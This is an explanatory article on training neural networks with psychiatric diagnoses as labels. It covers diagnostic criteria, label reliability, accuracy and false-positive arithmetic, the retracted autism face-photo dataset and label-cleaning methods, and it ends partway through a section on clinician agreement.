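# Neural networks trained on psychiatric diagnoses: label reliability, accuracy limits and false positives

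## How psychiatric diagnoses become training labels

Researchers train neural networks, computer programs that learn patterns from examples, to detect depression, autism, schizophrenia and other mental disorders. The inputs include brain scans, recordings of speech, video of faces, medical records and social media posts. Developers usually collect data from people with and without a diagnosis, then adjust the network until its output matches the diagnosis. The diagnosis recorded for each person is called the label. The network learns to predict the labels and is then scored against them, so faults in the labels can affect both the model and its published accuracy figures.

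### The DSM and the ICD

Most psychiatric diagnoses follow one of two reference works. One is the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association. Its current edition, DSM-5-TR, appeared in 2022. For each disorder, it gives a code, a set of criteria and a description of matters such as prevalence and course. The association's introduction, *What is the DSM?*, stresses that the criteria are for trained professionals to evaluate. Courts, schools and insurers also use the manual.

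The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine. The 11th revision took effect in January 2022 and has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at some stage of adopting it. American clinicians apply DSM criteria and then enter an ICD code, still from a US version of the tenth revision, because there are no DSM codes, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer who downloads hospital records gets the ICD codes. AI systems trained on health data learn from observations that someone has already classified; as WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* puts it, they "do not learn from raw clinical observation".

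Laboratory tests cannot confirm most psychiatric diagnoses. Biomarkers are biological characteristics that a laboratory or scanner can measure, such as the blood protein doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Other fields of medicine have many of them, but psychiatry has almost none. According to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*, the DSM lists nearly 300 conditions, and the American Psychiatric Association's own researchers recognise an established biomarker for only one of them, Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 the association published plans to include biomarkers in a later edition if good ones are found.

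Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), by a member of the committee behind those plans, gives some reasons for the gap. The biological changes are subtle, upbringing and trauma matter a great deal, and a single diagnosis such as major depression probably covers several conditions that look alike but develop differently. For instance, about 30% of patients with depression have high levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. Measuring it may help identify a subgroup for treatment, but as a test for depression it would miss about 70% of patients.

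### Depression as a rule

Without a test, the diagnosis comes from a list. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint of the manual's text in a reference service for doctors, gives nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a marked change in weight or appetite; sleeping too little or too much; visible agitation or slowing; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A person meets the criteria for major depression when all of the following hold:

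- At least five of the nine symptoms have been present during the same two weeks, as a change from how the person was before.
- At least one of the five is depressed mood or loss of interest, the two core symptoms.
- The symptoms cause clinically significant distress, or impair the person's work, social life or another important area.
- No drug or other medical condition accounts for the episode, no psychotic disorder explains it better, and the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode (a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy).

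A person who has had low mood, insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration for the past month, and can no longer cope at work, is labelled "depressed" if no exclusions apply. The criteria require at least five symptoms, including at least one core symptom, which here is low mood. Without the guilt, the person would have only four symptoms and be labelled "not depressed", despite being scarcely better off. Someone with weight loss instead of low mood would not meet the criteria either, because none of the five symptoms would be core. People who do meet the criteria can have quite different symptoms, since 227 combinations qualify.

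A computer could, in a sense, apply the DSM criteria for a depressive episode, but a person has to supply the inputs. Montero-Espinoza (2025) notes in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* that the DSM mixes signs, which an observer can see, with symptoms, which only the patient can report. Weight loss, for example, is a sign, while indecisiveness is a symptom. The clinician has to rely on the patient's memory and candour to establish whether low mood was present "nearly every day", and then judge whether the distress is "clinically significant". After a bereavement, the manual explicitly requires clinical judgement about whether the patient is having a depressive episode on top of ordinary grief.

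The ICD's rule is similar but not identical. Mario Maj, who chaired WHO's working group on mood and anxiety disorders, writes in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* that the diagnosis requires five of ten symptoms, including a core symptom, for two weeks, with significant impairment. The previous revision required only four symptoms, according to *Affective disorders*, which compares the two revisions. A patient with the same four symptoms could therefore be correctly given the label in an older dataset but not in a newer one.

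### How a network learns from labels

Training a network on such labels takes a few steps.

1. The developer assembles examples. Each one pairs an input, say a recording of someone's speech turned into numbers, with a label: 1 for depressed, 0 for not depressed.
2. The network multiplies and adds the input numbers using a large set of adjustable values, its weights, and produces an output between 0 and 1.
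3. A formula turns the gap between output and label into a penalty. A common choice is −log(*p*) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, where *p* is the output. For a person with label 1, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.3 costs about 1.2.
4. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over all the examples many times.
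5. The developer runs the finished network on people whose data played no part in training, and compares its outputs with their labels.

None of these steps uses the person's true condition. Suppose that 100 people have recordings the network cannot tell apart, and that clinicians labelled 60 of them depressed. The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 for each of them, regardless of how many really were depressed. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training pushes the output towards the probability that a person with such a recording *has the label*. If clinicians give the label more readily to women than to men with the same symptoms, and the recording reveals the speaker's sex, a network that does the same gets the lowest penalty.

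In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) used the health records of 644,387 adults at US community clinics to train models to predict depression under three different labels. The first was the healthcare provider's diagnosis. The second was the patient's own score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, with only a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 counted as depression. The third required patient and provider to agree. The models were decision trees, which are simpler than neural networks and easier to inspect, but depend on labels in the same way.

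The models relied on different predictors depending on which label they were trained on. Only anxiety was consistently important under all three labels. Demographic features mattered a lot when the label came from the provider and much less otherwise, yet provider labels also gave better accuracy figures. Providers may diagnose depression more readily in some groups than in others, and the model may have learned that pattern. Depression may also really be more common in those groups. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the records alone or from the accuracy figures.

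Some developers use questionnaire scores as labels instead of clinicians' diagnoses because the scores are easy to get. If they then claim that their model matches a clinician, they commit what *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) calls "conceptual overfitting", in which the model fits the scores but leaves out the rest of what a diagnosis involves.

Developers train general language models, the kind behind chatbots, mainly to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The text includes psychiatry textbooks and online discussion of symptoms, but training doesn't require a set of patients labeled with diagnoses. Researchers then give the model a description of a case, ask for a diagnosis, and compare the answer with the DSM diagnosis attached to the case. Because this label is used only for scoring, an error in it can't affect the model's training, but it can cause a correct answer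 to be marked wrong. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of this kind, notes that most earlier work relied on textbook cases or social media posts, because privacy rules and a shortage of expert labels make real clinical records hard to get.

Results from one kind of system do not carry over to the other, and Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review of the field, keeps the two bodies of evidence apart for that reason. (A developer can also take a language model and train it further on labelled patients. For present purposes it then counts as a network trained on labels.)

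### Reliability and validity

A diagnosis can be a poor training label because its reliability or its validity is low. Reliability is the extent to which separate assessments of the same person agree. Researchers usually report it as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Validity is the extent to which a diagnostic category corresponds to a real and distinct condition.

A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. If a manual defined "tallness disorder" as a height above 190 centimetres, clinicians would agree almost perfectly on who had it, but tallness still would not be a disorder. Psychiatry has faced a similar problem since 1980, when the third edition of the DSM introduced explicit criteria. Montero-Espinoza recounts that its makers set out to improve reliability and hoped that validity would follow. By most accounts reliability did improve, although *Large language models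 for the mental health community* describes agreement under the current manual as variable. Validity is still in dispute. A July 2026 opinion article in Psychiatric Times criticizes the plans for the next edition for again passing over the question of whether the diagnoses are real.

A network that predicts a diagnosis well does not settle whether the diagnosis corresponds to a single biological condition. *Beyond DSM Categories* (Szarpak, Rybczynski and colleagues, 2026) states, "Predictive success authenticates performance, not the nature of the construct being predicted." The paper also grants that a category can be useful to clinicians, and even help predict a patient's prospects, without matching any such condition. That seems right, and it means that weak validity alone is no reason to dismiss a model. A model that reliably reproduces a useful diagnosis may be worth having, though its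 developer cannot claim to have found the disease.

### Measuring accuracy

To score a model, a study needs a diagnosis that it treats as correct. Machine-learning researchers often call this "ground truth". *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) suggests "gold standard" where the answer depends on human judgement, and medical researchers also speak of a reference diagnosis, which is the plainest term. It usually comes from a structured interview, with fixed questions and rules, or from a panel of experts. The usual measures of accuracy all compare the model with it. Here are invented results for 100 people, 20 of whom have the disorder according to the reference diagnosis:

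| | Disorder present | Disorder absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Model negative | 5 | 68 | 73 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the model classifies as positive, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model classifies as negative, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 15 of 27, or 56%. PPV is the relevant figure for a patient with a positive result, and it falls as the disorder gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

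The model in the table has a plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, of 83%. A program that called everybody healthy would score 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is not inflated by the large share of healthy people. By this measure the model scores 80% and the program scores 50%, which is chance level.

Most networks produce a score, which counts as positive above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more people with the disorder but also wrongly flags more people without it. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC is not tied to a particular threshold, it does not show how many people a clinic would wrongly flag. Morgado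 therefore asks for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, and for calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates (for example, whether about 30 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% have the disorder). The decision trees of Tonge and Adams had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64. The most sensitive tree had a sensitivity of 0.33, so it missed two thirds of the people with the label.

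Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and they also use these measures to assess labels. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) used a language model to label social media posts for mental health disclosures, then had people check a sample. The automatic labels had a recall of 0.977 and a precision of 0.276, so they caught nearly every post that the reviewers counted as a disclosure, but almost three quarters of the posts they flagged were false positives. A classifier trained on those labels could score very well against them by making the same mistakes.

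### Wrong results, wrong diagnoses and different uses

A false positive is a positive test result for someone who, by the reference diagnosis, does not have the disorder. The table contains 12 false positives. A clinician may still catch an error of this kind. Misdiagnosis means giving a person a diagnosis whose criteria they do not meet, and it includes diagnosing the wrong disorder, as when someone with bipolar disorder is told they have major depression.

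Overdiagnosis can mean diagnosing people who do not meet the criteria, or diagnosing people who meet them but gain nothing from the diagnosis, perhaps because their symptoms would soon have passed. Writers do not always say which they mean. Accuracy tables cannot show the second kind, because each of those people counts as a correct positive.

How much these errors matter depends on what the model is used for. Three uses are easy to confuse, and evidence that a model works for one is weak evidence that it works for the others.

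Screening means testing a population in which most people do not have the disorder. A screening study should therefore recruit people consecutively, from a population where the disorder is about as common as it will be in practice, and report positive predictive value (PPV). It should also measure whether people who screen positive benefit.

A clinician who already suspects a disorder needs a model that can distinguish it from similar conditions, because many referred patients without the disorder will have something that resembles it. A model that has only been shown to separate patients from healthy volunteers has not been tested on this task. Its developer needs to test it on referred patients and find out whether its results improve the clinician's decisions.

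Healthy volunteers don't help in testing whether a model can tell one disorder from another. An emergency doctor with a psychotic patient may need to know whether the patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so the study has to include both groups and report which disorder the model mistakes for which. The diagnostic criteria can make such distinctions hard. A manic or hypomanic episode at any time in a person's life rules out major depression in favour of bipolar disorder, but a scan or voice recording made this week may show no trace of an episode ten years ago.

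The order of questions matters in judging a model trained on psychiatric diagnoses, because 90% accuracy means little until one knows which labels the model was scored against.

1. What is the model for: screening, helping with a suspected disorder, or deciding between disorders?
2. Where did the labels come from? Who made each diagnosis, and was it from an interview, a billing code, a questionnaire or the person's own account?
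3. Would a second clinician who assessed the same people have given the same diagnoses?
4. If some labels are wrong, are the errors random or do they follow a pattern, and what have they done to the network and to its measured accuracy?
5. Does the disorder have clear enough boundaries for a yes-or-no answer, or do many people in the dataset also meet the criteria for something else?
6. What holds the model's accuracy down in new clinics and new patients: the labels, or too little information in the scans, recordings or text?
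7. Among the people who will actually take the test, how many will it wrongly flag, and what will happen to them next?

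## Tracing where the labels came from

Researchers usually explain in a sentence or two how they decided who had the disorder. A reader can use that explanation to place the labels in one of six groups. The table ranks the groups by the strength of the claim each can support, from strongest to weakest.

| Label source | What a model scored against it can claim to match | Main errors | Signs in the methods section |
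|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Careful diagnosis from all the evidence | Experts who trained alike can make the same mistake; unclear cases may disappear | How many experts, which records they saw, how many cases they could not settle |
| Structured interview | The manual's criteria, as far as the patient reported them | Poor memory or concealment; a single sitting | A named interview such as the SCID, who gave it, how long before the scan or recording |
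| Treating clinician's diagnosis | What clinicians at that clinic decide | Short visits, local habits, missed cases | A statement that patients met DSM criteria, with no interview named |
| Hospital or billing code | What staff entered in the record | Codes entered to justify a test or a payment; people who never sought help count as healthy | A list of ICD codes; a healthy group defined by having none of them |
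| Questionnaire cut-off | A score on that questionnaire | Grief, physical illness or a bad week can raise the score | A threshold, such as 10 or more on the PHQ-9 |
| Self-report online | What people write about themselves | Guesses, jokes and self-diagnosis; silence counts as health | Posts found by searching for a phrase; material gathered from websites |

Which source of labels is more reliable can depend on the details. A psychiatrist who has known a patient for ten years may well be right more often than an interviewer with a day's training. Good instruments also fail on people they were not designed for. For example, *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health* notes that the ADOS, a standard observation test for autism, has a high false-positive rate in adults with schizophrenia.

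Sometimes a paper's methods section doesn't make clear where its labels came from. In *Annotation Practices in Machine Learning Research On Depression*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Andrasz (2023) traced the labels behind 80 highly cited machine-learning papers on depression, adding other papers where needed to trace the data. Of all these papers, 95 described a single dataset. Appointed annotators had assigned labels in 62 of the 95 and had not in 19. Andrasz could not tell for the other 14, even after looking up the outside sources. Medical and psychiatric teams used human annotators more often than computer scientists did (81% against 64%).

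Even a psychiatrist's diagnosis is a poor test of a model if it comes from the same source as the model's inputs. Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, trained a simple statistical model on seven yes-or-no items taken from the DSM-5 criteria for autism. The model agreed with the psychiatrist's final diagnosis in 248 of 268 records, or 92.5%. But the items and the diagnosis came from related clinical assessments, so if a psychiatrist wrongly judged a criterion to be present, the same mistake could have affected both. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as agreement with an existing label.

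### The autism face dataset

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning datasets. The dataset had more than 2,900 photos, half labelled autistic and half not, according to The Transmitter's December 2025 investigation, *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Piosenka described the source as "websites devoted to the subject of autism". The non-autistic photos came from random web searches, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare*, one of the papers that used them.

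These labels are less reliable than the self-reported diagnoses in the bottom row of the table, because people who post about their own diagnosis at least know whether a doctor gave them one. Here, a photo was labeled "autistic" because of the page it came from, and a page about autism may also show siblings, classmates or models. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that without knowing who the children are, nobody can confirm that any of them do or do not have autism. There is also no sign that their families consented.

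Many researchers who used the photos described these problems themselves. *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning* (2020) calls the dataset "slightly unusual" because its publisher could get photos only from websites. *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children* mentions autism-related websites and Facebook pages as sources, and *Empirical Study of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis Using Facial Images* acknowledges that the photos came with no clinical history. *Identification of Autism in Children Using Static Facial Features* reports an AUC of 96.63% for its best model, but concludes that the model favoured for its confident predictions still needs testing on children diagnosed by an expert. The methods sections alone gave readers enough reason to disregard the accuracy figures.

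The photo counts are also inconsistent. *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare* gives 1,327 autistic and 1,613 non-autistic photos, although the dataset is supposed to be split evenly. The 2020 paper gives 1,327 as the size of the autistic training folder alone, so the later team may have mistaken that folder for the whole class.

Springer Nature's research integrity staff found the dataset while investigating two separate papers. They searched the publisher's other output and planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. The publisher had retracted five when The Transmitter reported the story, and it intended to remove the text of all but one of the 38. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications citing some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

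By March 2026 nearly all of Springer Nature's retractions were complete, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). IEEE had put expressions of concern, which warn readers but leave a paper standing, on 25 articles. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no notice. More retractions followed:

- PLOS One had already retracted two papers in December 2025. The authors of one replied that they had followed what they considered standard practice in AI and computer science, according to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2025).
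- Frontiers retracted two in May 2026. One team agreed with the decision, as *Retraction* (2026) in Frontiers in Robotics and AI records; the other, in Frontiers in Psychology, did not, according to *Retraction* (2026).
- Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted one in August, citing the lack of any "independent verification of an ASD diagnosis" in *RETRACTION* (2026).
- MDPI retracted three: one by Alam, Rashid and colleagues in August, and others by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini and by Akter, Ali and colleagues in October.

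Publishers have responded differently to the same fault. In April 2026 the Elsevier journal Heliyon issued only an expression of concern about one such paper. In a polemical blog post, *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, Smut Clyde (2026) quotes the notice and argues that undocumented labels make any conclusion worthless. That is hard to dispute for conclusions about accuracy.

The photos are still in use. Kaggle took down the original dataset by May 2022, but Piosenka moved it to Google Drive and other users posted copies, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in June 2026, trained a network on 2,936 photos from a public autism face dataset and describes the dataset as "widely used".

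Popular datasets have misled researchers in other fields too. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a dataset of supposed stroke patients that included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, told Kaggle that the data were nonsense, but the site removed them only after a journal complained about copyright. Users of another suspect stroke dataset defended their choice by saying that more than 100 earlier papers had used it, a figure they took from Barnett's work criticising the dataset.

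### How a network scores well on bad labels

Bishop also pointed out that the children's poses, expressions and lighting vary so much that a real facial difference would be hard to detect. Yet the published accuracies are high, perhaps partly because the two halves of the dataset came from different places.

Suppose that 80% of the photos from autism websites are small, heavily compressed files, compared with 20% of those from general web searches. A network that labels only the compressed files "autistic" gets 80% of both classes right, although compression has nothing to do with autism. Testing on held-out photos doesn't reveal the problem, because they came from the same two sources. Backgrounds, cropping, camera quality and the age or sex of the children can also indicate a photo's source. A network can combine dozens of such clues, each too weak for a person to notice.

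Networks are very good at telling which collection an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) mixed images from several large general-purpose collections and trained networks to identify the source of each one. Four of five network designs were right more than 80% of the time, and the fifth, a much older design, was right 77.8% of the time. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) notes that others have run the same kind of test on 15 public collections of brain MRI scans, so the worry extends beyond photographs.

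One check is to remove the object that the network is supposed to classify. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how Model and Shamir kept only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image. A network that still beats chance on those patches must be using something other than the object. Anyone with a face dataset could run this check in an afternoon.

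Testing a network on children from somewhere else is more demanding than testing it on held-out photos from the same dataset. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, trained a network on the Kaggle photos. It classified 82% of held-out Kaggle photos correctly. On photos from China, where the autistic children had clinical diagnoses, accuracy fell to between 51% and 54%, depending on the table in the paper. The network classified 98 of the 113 non-autistic children in the Chinese photos as autistic.

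Lu and Perkowski attribute the errors to race, since about 89% of the Kaggle children were white. Race may be part of the explanation, because adding Chinese photos to the training data cut the errors from 98 to 27. But the network could also have learned what pictures from the new sources look like, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Differences between sources may also have contributed to their best result, 95% accuracy for a network trained and tested only on the Chinese photos, because the autistic children's pictures came from a rehabilitation centre and the others from kindergartens and schools.

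Mohammadi and colleagues repeated the exercise in Iran with two networks trained on a Kaggle copy. Of 19 local children, one network classified 8 correctly and the other 13. After further training on other local children, the scores rose to 13 and 17. These numbers are very small. Staff had also filmed the autistic children in an autism clinic and the others in a kindergarten, so the networks may have improved by learning differences between the rooms rather than between the children's faces.

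### Errors in routine diagnosis

A dataset built from real patients avoids the worst of this, but routine diagnoses also contain errors. Researchers measure these errors by giving a structured interview to people a clinician has already diagnosed, or to everyone who attends a clinic.

For depression, the largest body of evidence comes from general practice. In *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009) pooled 41 studies, with about 50,000 patients, to compare family doctors' unaided judgement with an interview. The doctors had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 81%. About one patient in five at these clinics typically has depression, so for every 100 patients, doctors would correctly diagnose 10, miss 10 and wrongly label 15 as depressed. Many of the studies measured accuracy from a single visit, but doctors can correct a diagnosis when they see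 the patient again.

In *Clinician-identified depression in community settings*, Mojtabai (2013) studied 5,639 American adults who said a clinician had told them in the past year that they had depression. Of these, 38% met the criteria for a major depressive episode in that year. Some of the rest may have been well because their treatment was working, so 38% probably understates how often the clinicians were right. But it is close to the relevant figure for a developer who wants recordings of people who are currently depressed.

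Bipolar disorder shows a similar pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues (2008), in *Is bipolar disorder overdiagnosed?*, gave the SCID interview to 700 psychiatric outpatients. It confirmed the diagnosis in 43% of the 145 patients who reported an earlier diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Clinicians also miss cases, because patients tend to seek help when they are depressed and may not mention, or recognise, a past manic episode.

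The criteria for ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) in adults require symptoms in childhood, but the psychiatrist Joel Paris says in The Carlat Report's *Overdiagnosis in Psychiatry* that clinicians often ignore this requirement. Poor attention is also common in mood, anxiety, personality, sleep and substance use disorders, which may explain many of the complaints. Paris points to a New Zealand study that followed about 1,000 people from birth. Using its data, Moffitt and colleagues (2015) found that 90% of those with ADHD at age 38 had not had it as children. In the United States, Sibley, Rohde and colleagues (2018) followed a comparison group from age 10 to 25 and reviewed everyone whose symptoms seemed to begin late. A full assessment ruled out late-onset ADHD in about 95% of the people flagged by a symptom checklist, often because their problems occurred only alongside heavy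 substance use. A model trained on checklist scores would have learned from nearly all of those false positives as if they were real cases.

Some diagnostic errors vary with the patient's race. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) pooled American studies and found that Black patients were about 2.4 times as likely as white patients to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. Structured interviews did not remove the gap. The gap alone does not prove misdiagnosis, because poverty and discrimination may raise the true rate among Black patients. Gara and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence. They examined the records of 1,657 outpatients at one clinic and found that Black patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis were more likely than white ones to screen positive for major depression. Clinicians may have given too much weight to psychotic symptoms and too little to mood symptoms in Black patients.

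The imbalance is reversed in autism. Lu and Perkowski cite American figures of 17.2 autism diagnoses per 1,000 white children and 14.0 per 1,000 Latino children, and note that children from minorities are more likely to be diagnosed wrongly or late. Undiagnosed autistic children then end up in the "non-autistic" group of a dataset. More data from the same clinics would not correct either pattern, and a network that can infer race from a face or a voice can learn these patterns.

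### The argument that most diagnoses are false

In July 2025, a psychiatrist who writes as AffectiveMedicine argued that most psychiatric diagnoses made in ordinary practice are misdiagnoses. Awais Aftab, also a psychiatrist, summarizes the argument and replies to it in *Making Sense of a World Where Most Psychiatric Diagnoses Are False*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins.

The argument treats the clinician as a test. Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disorder, and a clinician with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

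| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician labels positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Clinician labels negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The clinician labels 890 of the 1,000 people correctly, but only 80 of the 170 positive labels are correct, a PPV of 47%. If a developer uses the people diagnosed at this clinic as the patient group, more than half of that group will not have the disorder. By contrast, only 20 of the 830 people labeled healthy have it. AffectiveMedicine's example also assumes 10% prevalence, but uses 85% for both sensitivity and specificity, which gives a PPV of 39%.

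Repeated assessments make a false positive more likely. If someone without the disorder sees five clinicians, each with a 10% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Patients do see several clinicians, and an old diagnosis tends to stay in the record.

How far the word "most" holds depends on prevalence. Wrong positive labels outnumber right ones when

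(1 − *prevalence*) × (1 − *specificity*) > *prevalence* × *sensitivity*.

Wrong positive labels outnumber right ones below a prevalence of 11% for the clinician in the table, and below 15% for the 85% example. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disorder, the same clinician would produce 400 correct and 50 wrong positive labels per 1,000 people, a PPV of 89%. So the arithmetic does not show that most diagnoses are false in every setting. But the re-interview studies of depression and bipolar disorder all confirmed fewer than half of the diagnoses. In general practice, about one patient in five was depressed, but the doctors' sensitivity (50%) and specificity (81%) were both lower than either example assumes. At those rates, wrong positive labels outnumber right ones below a prevalence of about 28%. The argument looks about right for those diagnoses in those settings.

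Aftab accepts the arithmetic and asks why, then, psychiatry isn't in chaos. One answer is that treatment depends less on the exact diagnosis than the manuals suggest. Common antidepressants help with depression, several anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a patient given the wrong one of these diagnoses may still get a suitable drug. Most of the harm comes from particular mistakes, such as taking bipolar disorder for ADHD and prescribing a stimulant that sets off mania.

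A diagnostic label can be good enough to choose a patient's first treatment but too poor to train a network to distinguish depression from anxiety.

Aftab's other answer is that calling a diagnosis false assumes there was a correct one to find. He suggests asking whether several competent clinicians, with a full history, information from relatives and plenty of time, would arrive at the same diagnosis. They would for florid mania or severe anorexia, so a different label is an error. They might never agree about a patient with a shifting mixture of low mood and worry, and there may be no correct diagnosis in that case. Better assessment can fix errors, but it can only document this kind of disagreement.

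### Getting better labels

The obvious improvement is to ask more than one clinician. Suppose three clinicians like the one in the table each assess all 1,000 people, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them wrongly label a healthy person is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Wrong positive labels fall from 90 to about 25, correct ones rise from 80 to about 90, and the PPV goes from 47% to 78%. Real gains will be smaller. The clinicians hear the same account from the same patient and have learned from the same textbooks, so they often make the same mistakes. (How often clinicians agree in practice is a separate measurement.)

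Consensus can also draw on more evidence than an interview gives. In 1983 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed the LEAD standard ("longitudinal, expert, all data"), in which experts follow the patient over time and use everything available, including relatives' accounts and the response to treatment. If a patient diagnosed with depression has a manic episode two years later, the experts can correct the diagnosis. The procedure is slow and expensive, so developers are more likely to afford it for a test set of a few hundred people than for a training set of many thousands. They should keep the experts' initial votes, because the final consensus doesn't show how many votes were close.

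Those votes can serve as labels. If two of three experts diagnose depression, the label can be 0.67 instead of 1, and the usual penalty becomes −[*q* log(*p*) + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], where *q* is the label and *p* is the network's output. The penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so training pushes the network toward intermediate outputs where the experts disagreed.

Label smoothing, one of the methods that *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* applies to medical records, moves every label a little towards the middle, say from 1 to 0.95, whether or not anyone doubted it. This can stop a network from becoming overconfident and needs no separate set of verified labels, but it adds no information about which patients were hard to diagnose.

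Software can also search for suspect labels. *Machine-Learning-Based Depression Detection Model from Electroencephalograph (EEG) Data* describes a study whose labels came from participants' own reports of what a clinician had diagnosed. The researchers cleaned them with a method called confident learning:

1. Train a model on the labels as they stand, and get its predicted probability of each diagnosis for each person.
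2. For each diagnosis, average the predicted probability among the people who have that label. This average is the threshold.
3. Flag anyone whose predicted probability for a *different* diagnosis reaches that diagnosis's threshold.

If people labelled depressed get an average predicted probability of depression of 0.7, someone labelled healthy who gets 0.8 is flagged as possibly mislabelled. The flag means only that the model and the label disagree, and either could be wrong.

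Checking a label requires someone to assess the case again. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* could test its methods properly because a program had extracted the original labels of its chest X-rays from medical records, and a board of radiologists had later re-assessed about 30,000 of the images. No image can settle a psychiatric diagnosis, so the equivalent in psychiatry is a new assessment of the patient.

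*Addressing Inaccurate Nosology in Mental Health* shows what can happen when researchers don't trace where their labels came from. The researchers had structural MRI scans of more than 1,400 people: patients with bipolar disorder, schizoaffective disorder or schizophrenia, their unaffected relatives, and healthy volunteers. They repeatedly trained support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier than neural networks, to predict each person's group from the scan. When every classifier misclassified a person, they treated the label as noise and assigned a new one based on the scan. This flagged about 65% of the diagnostic labels. Many of the changes moved people between the healthy group and the bipolar or schizophrenia groups.

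A healthy volunteer whose brain scan resembles those of patients still has no psychosis, so this result does not prove that 65% of the diagnoses were wrong. A simpler explanation is that the scans contain little information about which group a person belongs to. Relatives were the largest group, 581 of the 1,493 people listed, so a program that ignored the scans and called everybody a relative would disagree with 61% of the labels. The method did well in simulations, where the researchers knew which labels were wrong, but that does not show that it can distinguish a wrong label from an uninformative scan in real patients.

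Removing flagged people from a test set can also make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model's diagnosis matches the label for 150 of 200 people, or 75%. Software flags 40 of the other 50 as mislabelled, and the developer removes them. The same model now scores 150 out of 160, or 94%. If those 40 labels were correct and the people were just hard to diagnose, the model will still get similar patients wrong in the clinic. A developer can avoid this by asking clinicians who have not seen the model's output to reassess the flagged people and a random sample of the others, and by keeping everyone in the test set, including people the clinicians cannot agree on.

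## Measuring how far clinicians agree

The simplest way to check a diagnostic label is to ask a second clinician. Helena Kraemer, a statistician who worked on the reliability trials for DSM-5, told Psychiatric News in 2012 that if two clinicians give the same patient conflicting diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both can make the same mistake. Two clinicians who rarely diagnose a disorder will also agree about nearly every patient, whether or not they can recognise it, so researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance.

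### Kappa and alpha

The usual measure is

kappa = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

The invented clinician with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity assessed 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disorder. If a second, equally accurate clinician assesses the same people and the two make their errors independently, both diagnose the disorder in 64 of the 100 people who have it and 9 of the 900 who don't, so they share 73 positive diagnoses.

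| | Second clinician positive | Second clinician negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
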